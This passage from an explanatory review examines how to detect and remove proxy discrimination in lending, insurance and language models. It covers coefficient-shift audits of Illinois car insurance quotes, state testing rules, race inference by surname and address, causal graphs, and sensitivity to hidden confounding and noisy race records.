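Removing the sensitivity to one attribute increased the sensitivity to the other, so an insurer that protects only gender may make its prices depend more on marital status. Removing both sensitivities required the largest change to the probabilities. When there are many protected attributes, a solution may not exist. The last row shows a fallback, which solves the problem separately for each attribute and then finds the probabilities closest to all the solutions.

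The sensitivity measure captures only direct influence, and Miao and Pesenti leave indirect discrimination to future research.

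## Testing deployed models for proxy effects

Lenders and insurers can average out race or cancel a neighbourhood's effect because they control their own models. A regulator, journalist or researcher usually has only the final prices and some facts about the customers or the places where they live.

### The coefficient-shift test

Suppose an auditor suspects that neighbourhood acts as a proxy for race in a company's prices. The auditor runs two regressions:

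1. Regress the price on neighbourhood and on the rating factors that the auditor accepts as legitimate.
2. Add race and run the regression again.

If the coefficient on neighbourhood changes in the second regression, the coefficient in the first included some of the association between race and price. Pope and Sydnor compared coefficients this way to find the proxy effects that their averaging method removes. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026), the US Federal Trade Commission made the same comparison in 2007 to study credit-based insurance scores.

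The numerical model helps show what the shift measures. Suppose the auditor knows each applicant's race (A), neighbourhood (P) and prediction (R), but not their credit history (X). The table gives the coefficient on neighbourhood in the two regressions.

| Predictor | Without A | With A | Shift | Proxy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2X + 0.5P (race deleted) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2.29X (race and neighbourhood deleted) | 2.29 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
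| 2(X − P) (neighbourhood regressed out) | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2.75(X − 0.5P) (neighbourhood cancelled) | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 | 0 |
| X (race averaged out) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coefficient from the second regression equals the proxy effect in every row because race is the only confounder in the model and the auditor has not controlled for anything that neighbourhood affects. But the test reports the difference between the two coefficients, which is the part of the correlation that comes from race. This difference is largest for 2.75(X − 0.5P), which has no proxy effect.

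Huang and Hooker treat a shift as direct evidence that a variable acts as a proxy. In this model, a shift shows only that neighbourhood overlaps with race, and that race is related to the prediction in ways that neighbourhood doesn't account for. Both regressions describe applicants where they already live, so neither involves an intervention. The second coefficient matches the effect of an intervention only if the auditor has the right causal graph.

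An auditor who has data on more of the model's inputs may detect less. If the auditor also has credit history, regressing 2X + 0.5P on both inputs gives coefficients of exactly 2 and 0.5. The fit is perfect, so the shift from adding race is zero, although the proxy effect is still 1.5. The shift is also zero for any other linear model that doesn't take race as an input, if the auditor controls for all the model's inputs.

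It would be better to run the regressions on recorded repayment, Y, than on the predictions. Adding race then lowers the coefficient on neighbourhood from 0.5 to 0 and the coefficient on credit history from 2 to 1. The Federal Trade Commission's study used the cost of insurance claims as the outcome, but outside auditors rarely have claims data.

### Car insurance prices in Illinois

Huang and Hooker ran the test on Illinois price quotes that the news organisation ProPublica had used in a 2017 investigation. The quotes come from 34 insurers and 923 zip codes, and all are for liability cover for the same driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In 104 of the zip codes, at least half the residents were not White. The average quote in those zip codes was $482 a year, 36% more than the $356 average elsewhere, although the state's figure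 for losses per insured car was only 12% higher.

Before looking for proxies, Huang and Hooker compared prices directly, controlling for the state's loss figure and for whether a zip code was in Chicago. Every insurer charged more in zip codes with non-White majorities. The gap ranged from $34 to $158 a year, or 9% to 43%.

An ordinary significance test checks only whether such a gap differs from zero, so it would flag a gap of a few cents given enough data and miss a large one given too little. Huang and Hooker put the burden of proof on the insurer. An insurer passes only if the whole confidence interval for its gap lies within a tolerance. It fails if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise the result is "insufficient information". Insurers had to meet two tolerances, a gap of $18.51 (5% of the average premium) and a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25.

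All 34 insurers failed. Based on the intervals that Huang and Hooker report, 17 of them would have passed if the test had used only the ratio and not the stricter dollar limit.

For the coefficient-shift test, the choice of formula for the margin of error decided the result. The usual formula treats the two coefficients as independent estimates and adds their variances. In fact both come from the same prices in the same zip codes. If the sample happens to include some unusually expensive districts, both coefficients move together and most of the error cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other:

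Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′)

Here φ and φ′ are the coefficients without and with race. The usual formula leaves out the last term. Including it reduced the standard error of the shift by 92% on average. At Farmers Automobile, for instance, where the coefficient shifted by 22%, the test statistic rose from 1.07 to 12.59, passing the threshold of 1.645.

None of the 34 shifts was statistically significant with the usual formula, but all of them were with the corrected one. Sixteen also exceeded 10% of the original coefficient, the minimum Huang and Hooker had set for flagging an insurer. (Two passages in the paper refer to 17 insurers, but its full table of results has 34 significant shifts and 16 flags.) They say the 10% minimum is a judgement, and many insurers fall close to it. A minimum of 11% would have flagged 11 insurers instead of 16.

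The 34 companies are also not all independent cases. Geico General and Government Employees have identical results, and several other pairs from the same corporate group have nearly identical results.

The insurance industry had already objected to ProPublica's analysis of the same data. In 2017, James Lynch of the Insurance Information Institute argued that the state's loss figures are a poor substitute for each insurer's own estimate of risk. Huang and Hooker acknowledge that the loss figures are averages for 2012 to 2014 but the quotes are from 2017, and that insurers may use legitimate rating factors that are missing from the data.

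This objection affects both tests. Suppose an insurer set prices only by its own accurate estimate of risk, and the state's figures understated risk in zip codes with non-White majorities. The auditor would find a price gap after controlling for the state's figures. Adding race would also shift the coefficient on those figures, because race would stand in for the risk they miss. The objection applies especially to the coefficient-shift test because the suspected proxy was the state's loss figure itself, the only rating variable in the public data.

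Still, the same driver in the same places faced a gap of 9% at one insurer and 43% at another. A single error in the state's figures can't easily explain such a range, unless the insurers' losses in those places differed just as widely. Insurers could settle the question by releasing their loss data. Until they do, the audit is good evidence that prices differ with the racial make-up of a neighbourhood, but only weak evidence about proxies.

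### State testing rules

Colorado came closest to making insurers run such tests. A 2021 law, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) summarises, forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, sex and several other characteristics, including through outside data or predictive models. In September 2023, the state's Division of Insurance drafted testing rules for life insurers. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe the procedure:

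1. Each year, the insurer infers applicants' race from their names and addresses.
2. It regresses approvals and premiums on inferred race, controlling for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. If it finds a statistically significant gap of more than 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5% of the average premium, it tests the outside data in its model one variable at a time. The draft specifies the coefficient-shift test for this step.

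More than three years later, the Division has not adopted these rules. In a bulletin reissued on June 10, 2026, it told life, car and health insurers that their annual reports need not describe any such testing until it adopts them, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Colorado does regulate how insurers govern their models, and it extended these governance rules from life insurers to car and health insurers effective October 15, 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025).

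In June 2024, the American Council of Life Insurers proposed a different test that would also control for the model's own output, so it would detect only racial gaps that the output does not already contain. This would leave little to detect, because if premiums follow the model's score exactly, controlling for the score removes every gap, including any that a proxy introduced into the score.

New York gives insurers more freedom. In a July 2024 circular letter, its Department of Financial Services encourages them to measure whether their prices and underwriting affect protected groups disproportionately. The department doesn't prescribe a method or expect insurers to collect more data on race, and it allows them to infer race using accepted statistical methods. Huang and Hooker note that a draft of the letter listed several measures without specifying whether insurers should first control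 for differences in risk. In Illinois, the choice of whether to control for risk would have changed the average gap considerably.

Connecticut is proposing ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026). Colorado has replaced its general AI law with one that drops some of the old law's obligations (Mondaq, *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*). Draft rules under the new law would take effect on January 1, 2027. The US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to give businesses at least 12 months after it publishes the final rules (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

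### Audits that have to guess race

Colorado's draft and New York's letter both allow for insurers that don't know their customers' race. The usual way to infer it is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the area where they live:

Pr(race | surname, area) ∝ Pr(race | surname) · Pr(area | race)

The first factor comes from census tables of surnames, and the second is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. Colorado's draft specifies a version that adds first names. An auditor who uses either version to test for the influence of neighbourhood is therefore estimating race partly from neighbourhood.

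Xin and colleagues measured how inferring people's race affects an audit. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose registration records include self-reported race, and assigned each one the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same zip code. They then inferred each voter's race from name and address and repeated the analysis.

The method classified 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as White. Of the voters it classified as Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White. The table shows how many more dollars a month each group paid than White voters did.

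| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

The middle column isolates the error caused by assigning voters to the wrong racial group. Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-reported race, then compared the inferred groups. The gaps shrink because each inferred group includes some voters who belong in another. White voters were the largest group and had the lowest premiums, so those misclassified into other groups pulled those groups' averages down.

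In the last column, which uses the actual premiums, the inferred gap for Black voters is 29% larger than the true one. The method's errors vary with the racial makeup of an area because it uses where people live to infer their race. For every 100 Black voters a zip code had beyond the statewide proportion, the method's count of Black voters rose by about 22 relative to the true count. It tends to classify White residents of mostly Black areas as Black, and Black residents of mostly White areas as White. Premiums also depend on the area, so the inferred gap partly measures the difference between neighbourhoods.

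Even after controlling for age, gender and each zip code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was $1.74 with self-reported race but $2.27 with inferred race. This distortion may be smaller in an insurer's own records, because premiums in this study varied only by zip code, age and gender, which gave location an unusually large role.

Errors in the race data also weaken the coefficient-shift test. For the predictor 2X + 0.5P, the shift is 1 when the auditor knows each applicant's A. If the auditor has only A plus independent noise with the same variance as A, the second regression removes less of race's influence. The coefficient on neighbourhood then falls from 2.5 to 2.17 instead of 1.5, so the shift is only a third as large. If the noise depends on neighbourhood, as it does with BISG, the shift could be too large or too small.

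The law firm Debevoise raised the same concern about Colorado's draft in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), warning that estimating every applicant's race would introduce a significant error rate. Xin and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could hold data on people's actual race and run the analysis for insurers. Without that arrangement, they recommend using audits based on estimated race to find possible problems, not to prove discrimination.

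### Testing and adjusting individual inputs

A company can also examine its inputs before it trains a model. Sharma's test that flagged "Husband" and "Wife" in the Adult census data does this one feature at a time. Sharma's employer, the lender Upstart, funded the research and has pending patent applications on the methods.

The test measures proxy capacity, not proxy use, so it needs no prices or predictions. It divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten equal-sized bins, and finds the region where the protected group's share is highest. It flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold

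T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole population. B is the required strength of evidence, meaning how many times likelier a member of the group is to fall in the region than a non-member. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for one that makes up a fifth, and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would demand far stronger evidence for the smallest group, with B equal to 614.

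Searching for the most revealing region finds proxies that averages miss. In the Adult dataset, the test flagged China, India and Vietnam as countries of birth that reveal membership of the group "Asian-Pacific Islander". Mutual information, a common measure of how strongly two variables are related on average, was higher for "United States" than for any of the three.

The company has to choose B and the size of the regions, and Sharma offers no universal values. When the company has only inferred people's race, Sharma lowers the threshold to allow for errors in those inferences. That correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the feature under test, so it fails for zip codes, the most familiar proxy, if the company inferred race from addresses.

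Companies usually delete a feature they identify as a proxy. Sharma instead proposes keeping it and adding a correction to each person's value. A second model computes the correction from the person's unflagged features. Training rewards this model for lowering the group's highest share in any region and penalises it for large corrections. The model uses people's group membership during training, but not when the company scores new applicants.

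On simulated data, every flagged feature passed the test after correction. When the feature was a strong predictor of the outcome, the corrected version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deleting the feature would have lost. Sharma also used the method on Californian census data, in a model predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. The test flagged education because people without a high-school diploma disproportionately belonged to the census category "some other race", which made up 12% of the population.

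| Version of the education feature | Group's highest share in any region | AUC gained over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Random noise added | 0.195 | −0.0003 |
| Corrected by a neural network | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Corrected by decision trees | 0.154 | 0.0077 |

Both corrections kept about three-quarters of the accuracy gained from education. Adding random noise removed the entire gain, even though it hid less of the group information than the corrections did. The gain was small, however, at about one point of AUC.

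The correction may hide the proxy from the test without reducing its influence. In the numerical model, suppose the lender flags neighbourhood but not credit history. It could replace P with P − 0.67X, which is independent of race, so the new column would pass any test that examines it alone. But the lender then retrains on this column together with credit history, and the most accurate predictor is

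2.33X + 0.5(P − 0.67X) = 2X + 0.5P

This is the same predictor as before, with the same proxy effect of 1.5. The final model receives the features that determine the correction, so it can always undo the correction if it is flexible enough. This may explain some of the accuracy the corrected features retained. Sharma acknowledges that features that pass individually can still reveal group membership in combination, and says companies need separate checks for that.

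Some auditors want to examine a single decision rather than a whole model. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) starts from sets of facts about a person that guarantee the decision whatever else is true of them, and contain no unnecessary facts. It calls such a set a factor of proxy discrimination if every real applicant who fits it has the same gender. In its example, a classifier trained on German credit records rates a man named Yahya as a good risk. The facts that guarantee his rating include being single and borrowing to buy a car, and no woman in the data matches both.

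Sonna and Grastien conclude that Yahya got his rating primarily because of his gender, but this doesn't follow. The facts that guarantee the rating don't include gender, so the classifier would give a woman with the same facts the same rating. The data happen to contain no such woman. Like Sharma's test, the method detects information about gender but reveals little about whether changing gender or a proxy would change the decision.

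### Names and dialects in language models

Language models take text as input, so an auditor can change a proxy directly. For example, the auditor can submit the same résumé under two names, or the same loan application in two dialects, and compare the model's answers. Because the two texts are otherwise the same, confounding is not a problem, and the auditor does not need a causal graph or data on anyone's race.

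Swapping the name on a finished résumé leaves the rest of the text fixed, so the comparison measures the name's direct influence and not its total effect. In a study by Leininger and colleagues, the name affected how language models worded the résumés they wrote. If an employer's screening model reacted to those differences in wording, the swap would not reveal it.

An auditor could capture this part of the effect by changing the name before the résumé is written, then passing each resulting résumé to the screening model. This would still leave out the name's effect on the applicant's earlier career.

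Dialect tests change more of the text than name tests do, and the text doesn't have to mention race. Sharma recounts that in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models assign worse outcomes to speakers of African American English in hypothetical situations, based on dialect alone.

Holding everything else equal is harder in a dialect test than in a name test, because a name takes up a single line while dialect affects vocabulary and grammar throughout the text. Two versions with the same meaning may still differ in how formal they seem, so part of the measured effect could be a reaction to informality. Whether to subtract that part is debatable, since treating a dialect as informal may be one way people and models discriminate against its speakers.

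A 2026 study by Kritee Kondapally and colleagues found that bias against dialects increases when a model compares texts in different dialects side by side. An audit that scores one application at a time may therefore underestimate the bias of a system that ranks applicants against one another, which is closer to how employers choose whom to interview.

These results make unawareness an unpromising remedy for language models. In 2025, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argued that general-purpose models cannot satisfy it, partly because they can infer a person's group from the text they receive. A lender can inspect each input on a credit model's fixed list, but a free-text job application has no such list, and a hobby, a school or a turn of phrase may hint at the applicant's race or gender.

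Sharma suggests filtering the text before the model reads it. A classifier would estimate how strongly each text reveals the writer's group. If the text revealed too much, another program would delete explicit references to the group or rewrite the text in standard English. Sharma cautions that researchers have not yet tested thoroughly whether such rewriting preserves the meaning, and presents no experiments on the filter. Rewriting would address the direct influence of dialect, but a faithful rewrite would keep the applicant's schools, jobs and address, including any effects that race or neighbourhood had on them.

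A developer with access to the model's internals could instead edit how it represents the text. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and some combinations of these numbers may track the race or gender associated with a name. The developer could estimate such a combination by averaging the difference between the numbers for two sets of texts, then subtract it whenever the model runs.

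The effect of such an edit would depend on the texts used to find the combination. If the two sets differed only in the names, the edit would target the name's direct influence. If they were real applications from people of different races, the edit would also target everything else that varies between those people, such as schools and jobs. Removing all of that would resemble regressing out the neighbourhood score, which overshot in the numerical model.

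## What happens when the causal graph is wrong or incomplete

An auditor can swap the name on a résumé without a causal graph, but a lender that wants to cancel a neighbourhood's effect needs one, along with an estimate of β, the amount by which a point of neighbourhood (P) raises credit history (X). The graph and the estimate are correct by definition in the numerical model, but a real lender could get either wrong.

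### Where graphs come from

Experiments give the strongest evidence that an arrow belongs in the graph. If randomly assigned names change how many callbacks applicants get, an arrow runs from the name to the callback. But analysts can test few arrows in a lending graph this way, so they mostly rely on expert judgement or on causal discovery algorithms, which infer arrows from patterns in existing data. According to *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), learning a graph from observational data alone may be unrealistic, and combining algorithms with expert knowledge could be more reliable.

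A template can make the expert's job easier. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) introduces the Standard Fairness Model, in which the analyst sorts variables into four roles: the protected attribute, the outcome, confounders, and mediators, which carry the attribute's effect to the outcome. For the lender, neighbourhood and credit history would both be mediators, so the template does not specify the arrow between them, which the lender most needs to know.

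Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, compare the main discovery algorithms:

- **PC** starts with a connection between every pair of variables. It deletes a connection if the two variables are independent among people who share the same values of some other variables. The pattern of deletions then fixes the direction of some arrows.
- **FCI** works similarly but allows for hidden common causes.
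- **GES** looks for the graph that fits the data best, with a penalty for complexity.
- **LiNGAM** assumes linear effects and noise that is not normally distributed. Predicting an effect from its cause then leaves an error that is independent of the cause, which usually fails in the other direction.

None of these would recover the lender's graph. The only independence in the numerical model is between neighbourhood and repayment, among people with the same race and credit history. PC would correctly delete the connection between those two, but no amount of data would let it find the direction of any of the other five, because ten graphs fit the data equally well. LiNGAM can't help because the noise is normally distributed.

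Common sense rules out eight of the ten, since race comes before everything else and repayment comes last. The two that remain differ only in the arrow between neighbourhood and credit history. Perhaps neighbourhoods affect credit, or perhaps landlords check credit and turn some people away. The second story generates exactly the same data with the equations X = 1.5A + noise and P = 0.4A + 0.4X + noise, if the noise variances are 1.25 and 0.8. But the proxy effects are different:

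| Predictor | Proxy effect if P → X | Proxy effect if X → P |
|---|---|---|
| 2X + 0.5P (race deleted) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.29X (race and neighbourhood deleted) | 1.14 | 0 |
| 2.75(X − 0.5P) (neighbourhood cancelled) | 0 | −1.38 |

If landlords are responsible, simple deletion works perfectly and cancellation is harmful. The lender can establish the direction of the effect by using the neighbourhood where an applicant grew up, which a later credit record cannot have affected. With current addresses, the effect probably runs both ways, and a graph without loops can't show both directions unless it separates the variables by date.

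Binkytė and colleagues found the same limit with simulated data. They generated 100,000 records from a known graph with six variables and seven arrows. PC, FCI and GES each found the correct direction of four arrows but did not determine the direction of the other three. LiNGAM recovered the correct graph when the noise was uniform, but not when it was normally distributed.

### Different graphs, different verdicts

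Binkytė and colleagues then applied several algorithms to real data, including the COMPAS records of defendants in Florida and the Adult census data. They gave the algorithms a rough ordering of the variables. Where an algorithm left the direction of an arrow undetermined, they calculated the effects for both directions. The table gives some of the resulting ranges in percentage points, where positive numbers mean a disadvantage for non-white defendants or for women.

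| Effect | Graphs from | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: race, total | PC, FCI and GES | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| COMPAS: race, through age and sex | PC | −6.4 | 9.6 |
| Adult: sex, total | GES | 15.7 | 19.6 |
| Adult: sex, through age and marital status | PC and FCI | −0.3 | 18.4 |

In the second row, reversing just one arrow, between race and age, changes the result from discrimination against non-white defendants to discrimination in their favour. The PC and FCI algorithms included an arrow from race directly to reoffending, while GES and SBCN, an algorithm designed for studying discrimination, did not.

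Some of this variation comes from arrows that no expert would draw, such as those between age and race, neither of which causes the other. The two are probably correlated among defendants for other reasons, such as whom the police arrest, and an analyst who represented those reasons separately would not have to draw an arrow in either direction. The total effects of sex in Adult are also fairly consistent, but their breakdown into paths is much less so, which is a problem for methods that remove only selected paths.

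Even the same algorithm can give different answers on the same dataset. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, also applied PC, FCI and GES to Adult. They found a direct arrow from sex to income with both PC and GES, while Binkytė and colleagues had found it with neither. The two teams used different sets of variables, which could alone explain the difference. Zanna and colleagues found no path from race to income with GES, and with FCI they found a fully directed path to income only from marital status.

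A graph from an expert is not necessarily a safer standard. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) worked with a medical expert to draw a graph for 299 heart-failure patients. The causal discovery algorithms recovered between 6 and 10 of its 27 connections. Switching from the expert's graph to the FCI algorithm's changed the estimated direct effect of gender on death from −6.9% to +3.2%, and the indirect effect from −4.5% to +5.0%. These reversals mean little because the standard deviations under the expert's graph were above 39%. The expert's graph also contained loops, which these algorithms do not allow.

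Small changes to a graph can also change the results of simple remedies. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports that dropping non-sensitive features from a model of the Adult data had significantly different results under a neighbouring graph.

One response is to use only what all the possible graphs have in common. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) tested this in simulations, using the GES algorithm to learn a partial graph. For graphs with 10 variables, average unfairness was 0.264 with all inputs, 0.203 without the protected attribute, and about 0.08 with the two proposed methods. A model built with the full true graph had zero unfairness. One of the two methods did about as well with the partial graph learned by GES as with the correct partial graph, so the remaining unfairness came mainly from the graph being incomplete. Results varied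 widely between simulated datasets.

### Hidden causes of neighbourhood and credit

A lender's causal graph can have every arrow pointing the right way and still leave out a variable. Suppose family wealth affects both where people live and how well they keep up with bills. In the numerical model, the noise terms N_P and N_X would then have some correlation ρ. Regressing credit history on race and neighbourhood would give a neighbourhood coefficient of 0.5 + ρ instead of 0.5, because people in better neighbourhoods also tend to be wealthier. If ρ is 0.2, the lender subtracts 0.7P when it should subtract 0.5P, and its predictor λ(X − 0.7P) has a proxy effect of −0.2λ.

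An instrumental variable avoids this problem. Suppose winners of a housing lottery live in neighbourhoods that are, on average, two points better than the losers' and have credit histories that are one point better. Dividing the second difference by the first gives a β of 0.5. Wealth doesn't distort the estimate because the lottery is random. But if the winners' neighbourhoods were only 0.1 points better, the lender would divide by 0.1, which multiplies any sampling error in the credit difference by ten. The estimate also applies only to people who move because they win, and a lottery for adults provides little evidence about the effect of growing up in a neighbourhood.

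Without a lottery, the lender could look for a natural experiment, in which something outside people's control determines where they live. Bakker and colleagues' study of children whose families moved partly resembles one, although families choose when and where to move.

Race itself can serve as the instrument only if it affects credit history through neighbourhood alone. It meets the other requirements, since it affects where people live and is not a result of their wealth. In the numerical model, however, a one-unit increase in race raises neighbourhood by 1 and credit history by 1.5, so using race as the instrument would give a β of 1.5, three times the true value.

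### How much confounding would matter

If the lender can't rule out a hidden cause, it can at least estimate how strong one would have to be to change its conclusions. This method, called sensitivity analysis, dates back to the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

Take a lender whose regression gives a slope of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, as in the numerical model. If N_P and N_X actually have correlation ρ, the same data imply that

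β = 0.5 − ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

The lender can then see how its options would perform for different values of ρ:

| ρ | True β | Proxy effect of 2.29X | Proxy effect of 2.75(X − 0.5P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.70 | 1.61 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.14 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.91 | −0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.42 | −0.86 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | −1.38 |

Cancellation leaves a smaller effect than deletion when ρ is below about 0.22. Above that, it leaves a larger effect than deletion does, in the opposite direction. Judging whether a correlation of 0.22 is plausible takes knowledge of the housing market, but it may well be, because the graph omits something as important as family wealth.

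*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) develops a sensitivity analysis for counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would be the same if their race were different. The method compares two models. Model A is the analyst's guess at the causal graph, with no hidden confounding. Model B has the same arrows but allows for hidden confounding by letting the noise terms correlate, up to a limit the analyst chooses.

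1. Fit Model A, calculate each person's noise terms, and train a predictor on them. If Model A is right, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
2. Fit Model B to the same data with a given correlation between the noise terms.
3. Use Model B to work out what each person's features would have been had their race been different.
4. Put those features through Model A's predictor, and average the squared change in the predictions.

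With two features, the analyst can repeat this for a range of correlations. With three or more, the worst combination doesn't always have every correlation at its limit, so Kilbertus and colleagues use gradient methods to search for it.

They tried the method on the US law-school data, with previous grades and admission test scores as the two features. Unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, then levelled off, and rose again above 0.9. They suspect that a slight misfit of the model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the second. A survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, with three measures of satisfaction as features and health as the outcome, gave a similar curve.

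In both cases, unfairness stayed below that of ordinary predictors, whether or not those predictors used race. This comparison offers limited reassurance because Kilbertus and colleagues used a different measure for the ordinary predictors. They calculated how far the ordinary predictors' results were from the fair predictor's, rather than how much those results would change if a person's race were different.

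Another reason not to apply these results to neighbourhoods is that a predictor can pass a sensitivity analysis for race but fail one for the proxy. If all effects are linear and nothing confounds race, a hidden cause of neighbourhood and credit history doesn't harm counterfactual fairness. With correlation ρ, the lender would estimate the noise in credit history as X − (0.5 + ρ)P − (1 − ρ)A. A point of race changes X by 1.5, P by 1 and A by 1, so the estimate changes by 1.5 − (0.5 + ρ) − (1 − ρ) = 0, because the errors in the two slopes cancel. But a point of neighbourhood changes the estimate by −ρ.

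Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, extended the approach to path-specific effects. Their method allows hidden causes that affect both race and other variables, and does not assume additive noise. They derive upper and lower bounds on each effect for a given strength of confounding, then train a neural network so that the worst-case effects stay within a set limit. In one simulation, the direct effect lay between 0.06 and 0.14 for an ordinary network, between 0.05 and 0.06 for one that assumed no hidden confounding, and between 0 and 0.01 for theirs.

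Schröder and colleagues also predicted sentences for drug offences from a survey of US prisoners. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while theirs predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in this data, so the result shows only that the constraint changed the predictions in the intended direction.

### Errors in the record of race

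All of this assumes that the lender knows race accurately, at least in its training data. Suppose instead that its record of A contains independent noise with variance 1. Neighbourhood then helps to predict a person's true A, even for people with the same recorded value:

E[A | recorded A, P] = (recorded A + P) / 3

Since X = A + 0.5P + N_X, regressing X on recorded A and P gives a slope of 1/3 for recorded A and 0.5 + 1/3, or about 0.83, for neighbourhood. The regression attributes part of race's effect to neighbourhood. A lender that uses the neighbourhood slope gets λ(X − 0.83P), which has a proxy effect of −0.33λ.

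| Noise variance in recorded A | Slope for P | Fitted predictor | Proxy effect | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.75(X − 0.5P) | 0 | 7.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 2.71(X − 0.67P) | −0.45 | 9.85 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.46(X − 0.83P) | −0.82 | 13.05 |
| No record of A | 1 | 2(X − P) | −1 | 16.5 |

Noisy records therefore lead the lender to go beyond correct cancellation, towards regressing out neighbourhood altogether. The predictor also loses accuracy, because subtracting too much of P removes useful information about race. More data would not help, because the lender would estimate a slope of 0.83 even from an unlimited sample.

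A lender that knows the variance of the noise can correct for it by subtracting that variance, here 1, from the variance of recorded A before solving for the slopes. This recovers the slopes of 1 and 0.5 exactly. The correction requires the noise to be independent of everything else, which it isn't if the lender infers race from names and addresses. If the lender infers race from neighbourhood alone, the inferred race is a copy of P, and no regression can separate the two.

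### Limits on collecting the attribute

Many lenders and insurers have no record of race. US rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants about it, with exceptions such as mortgage monitoring, for which they must ask. EU data protection law requires companies to have a specific legal ground for processing data on racial or ethnic origin. The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. Ceccon and colleagues point out that recent regulation requires efforts to detect and reduce bias but does not specify how companies should do so. Their measure of how well a dataset's features reveal a protected attribute works only if the dataset records that attribute.

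These limits protect people from having their race used against them, but make it harder to estimate β. Kilbertus describes cryptographic protocols for training a model under fairness constraints while people's sensitive data stay encrypted. The protocols also let an outside body check the finished model without seeing the model or the sensitive data. This may persuade more applicants to state their race, although it can't correct false answers or supply missing ones.

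The lender may be able to cancel the neighbourhood's effect without knowing anyone's race, because it needs only β, which researchers with access to linked census and credit records could estimate and publish. The lender would then be relying on an estimate from a different population.

### When the population changes

Whether a borrowed β still works depends on which part of the graph differs between the two populations. Suppose a second city is not segregated, so race has no effect on where people live. The predictor 2.75(X − 0.5P) still has a proxy effect of zero there, because the correction does not depend on the arrow from race to neighbourhood. The weight of 2.75 may no longer be the most accurate, but that is a separate problem. If a lender had instead regressed out neighbourhood, the right slope for its method would have fallen from 1 to 0.5.

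The correction fails if the effect of neighbourhood on credit changes. Suppose credit bureaus stopped recording unpaid phone and utility bills and β fell from 0.5 to 0.2. The unchanged predictor would then have a proxy effect of 2.75 × (0.2 − 0.5), or −0.83.

Selection can cause a similar error within a single city. A lender that keeps records only for people it approved might have data on just the half of applicants with the best credit histories. In that half, regressing X on race and neighbourhood gives a slope of 0.33 for neighbourhood, so the lender would subtract too little for every applicant.

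Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Fragility of Fairness* that analysts should state which population they want a fairness measure to describe. Even the pool of applicants may be the wrong choice. If a firm's reputation keeps most women from applying, the firm may still appear to treat women well in data on the few who do.

### Exposed assumptions or false precision

Defenders of causal graphs can reply that every method makes assumptions, and a graph at least makes them visible. Critics can look at the lender's graph and ask why it has no arrow from credit history to neighbourhood, but they could learn much less about a method's assumptions from a table of approval rates.

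Group criteria also depend on assumptions about the data, although usually fewer than methods that use causal graphs. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 standard fairness datasets and found that every one had a problem with how it measured outcomes, whom it included, or how the organisation's other policies affected the outcomes. They also found that if up to 5% of the outcomes were wrong and 5% of the population was missing, a predictor trained on the Adult dataset to satisfy equalized odds could, in the worst case, be as unfair as the measure allows. Demographic parity was more robust because it doesn't use outcomes.

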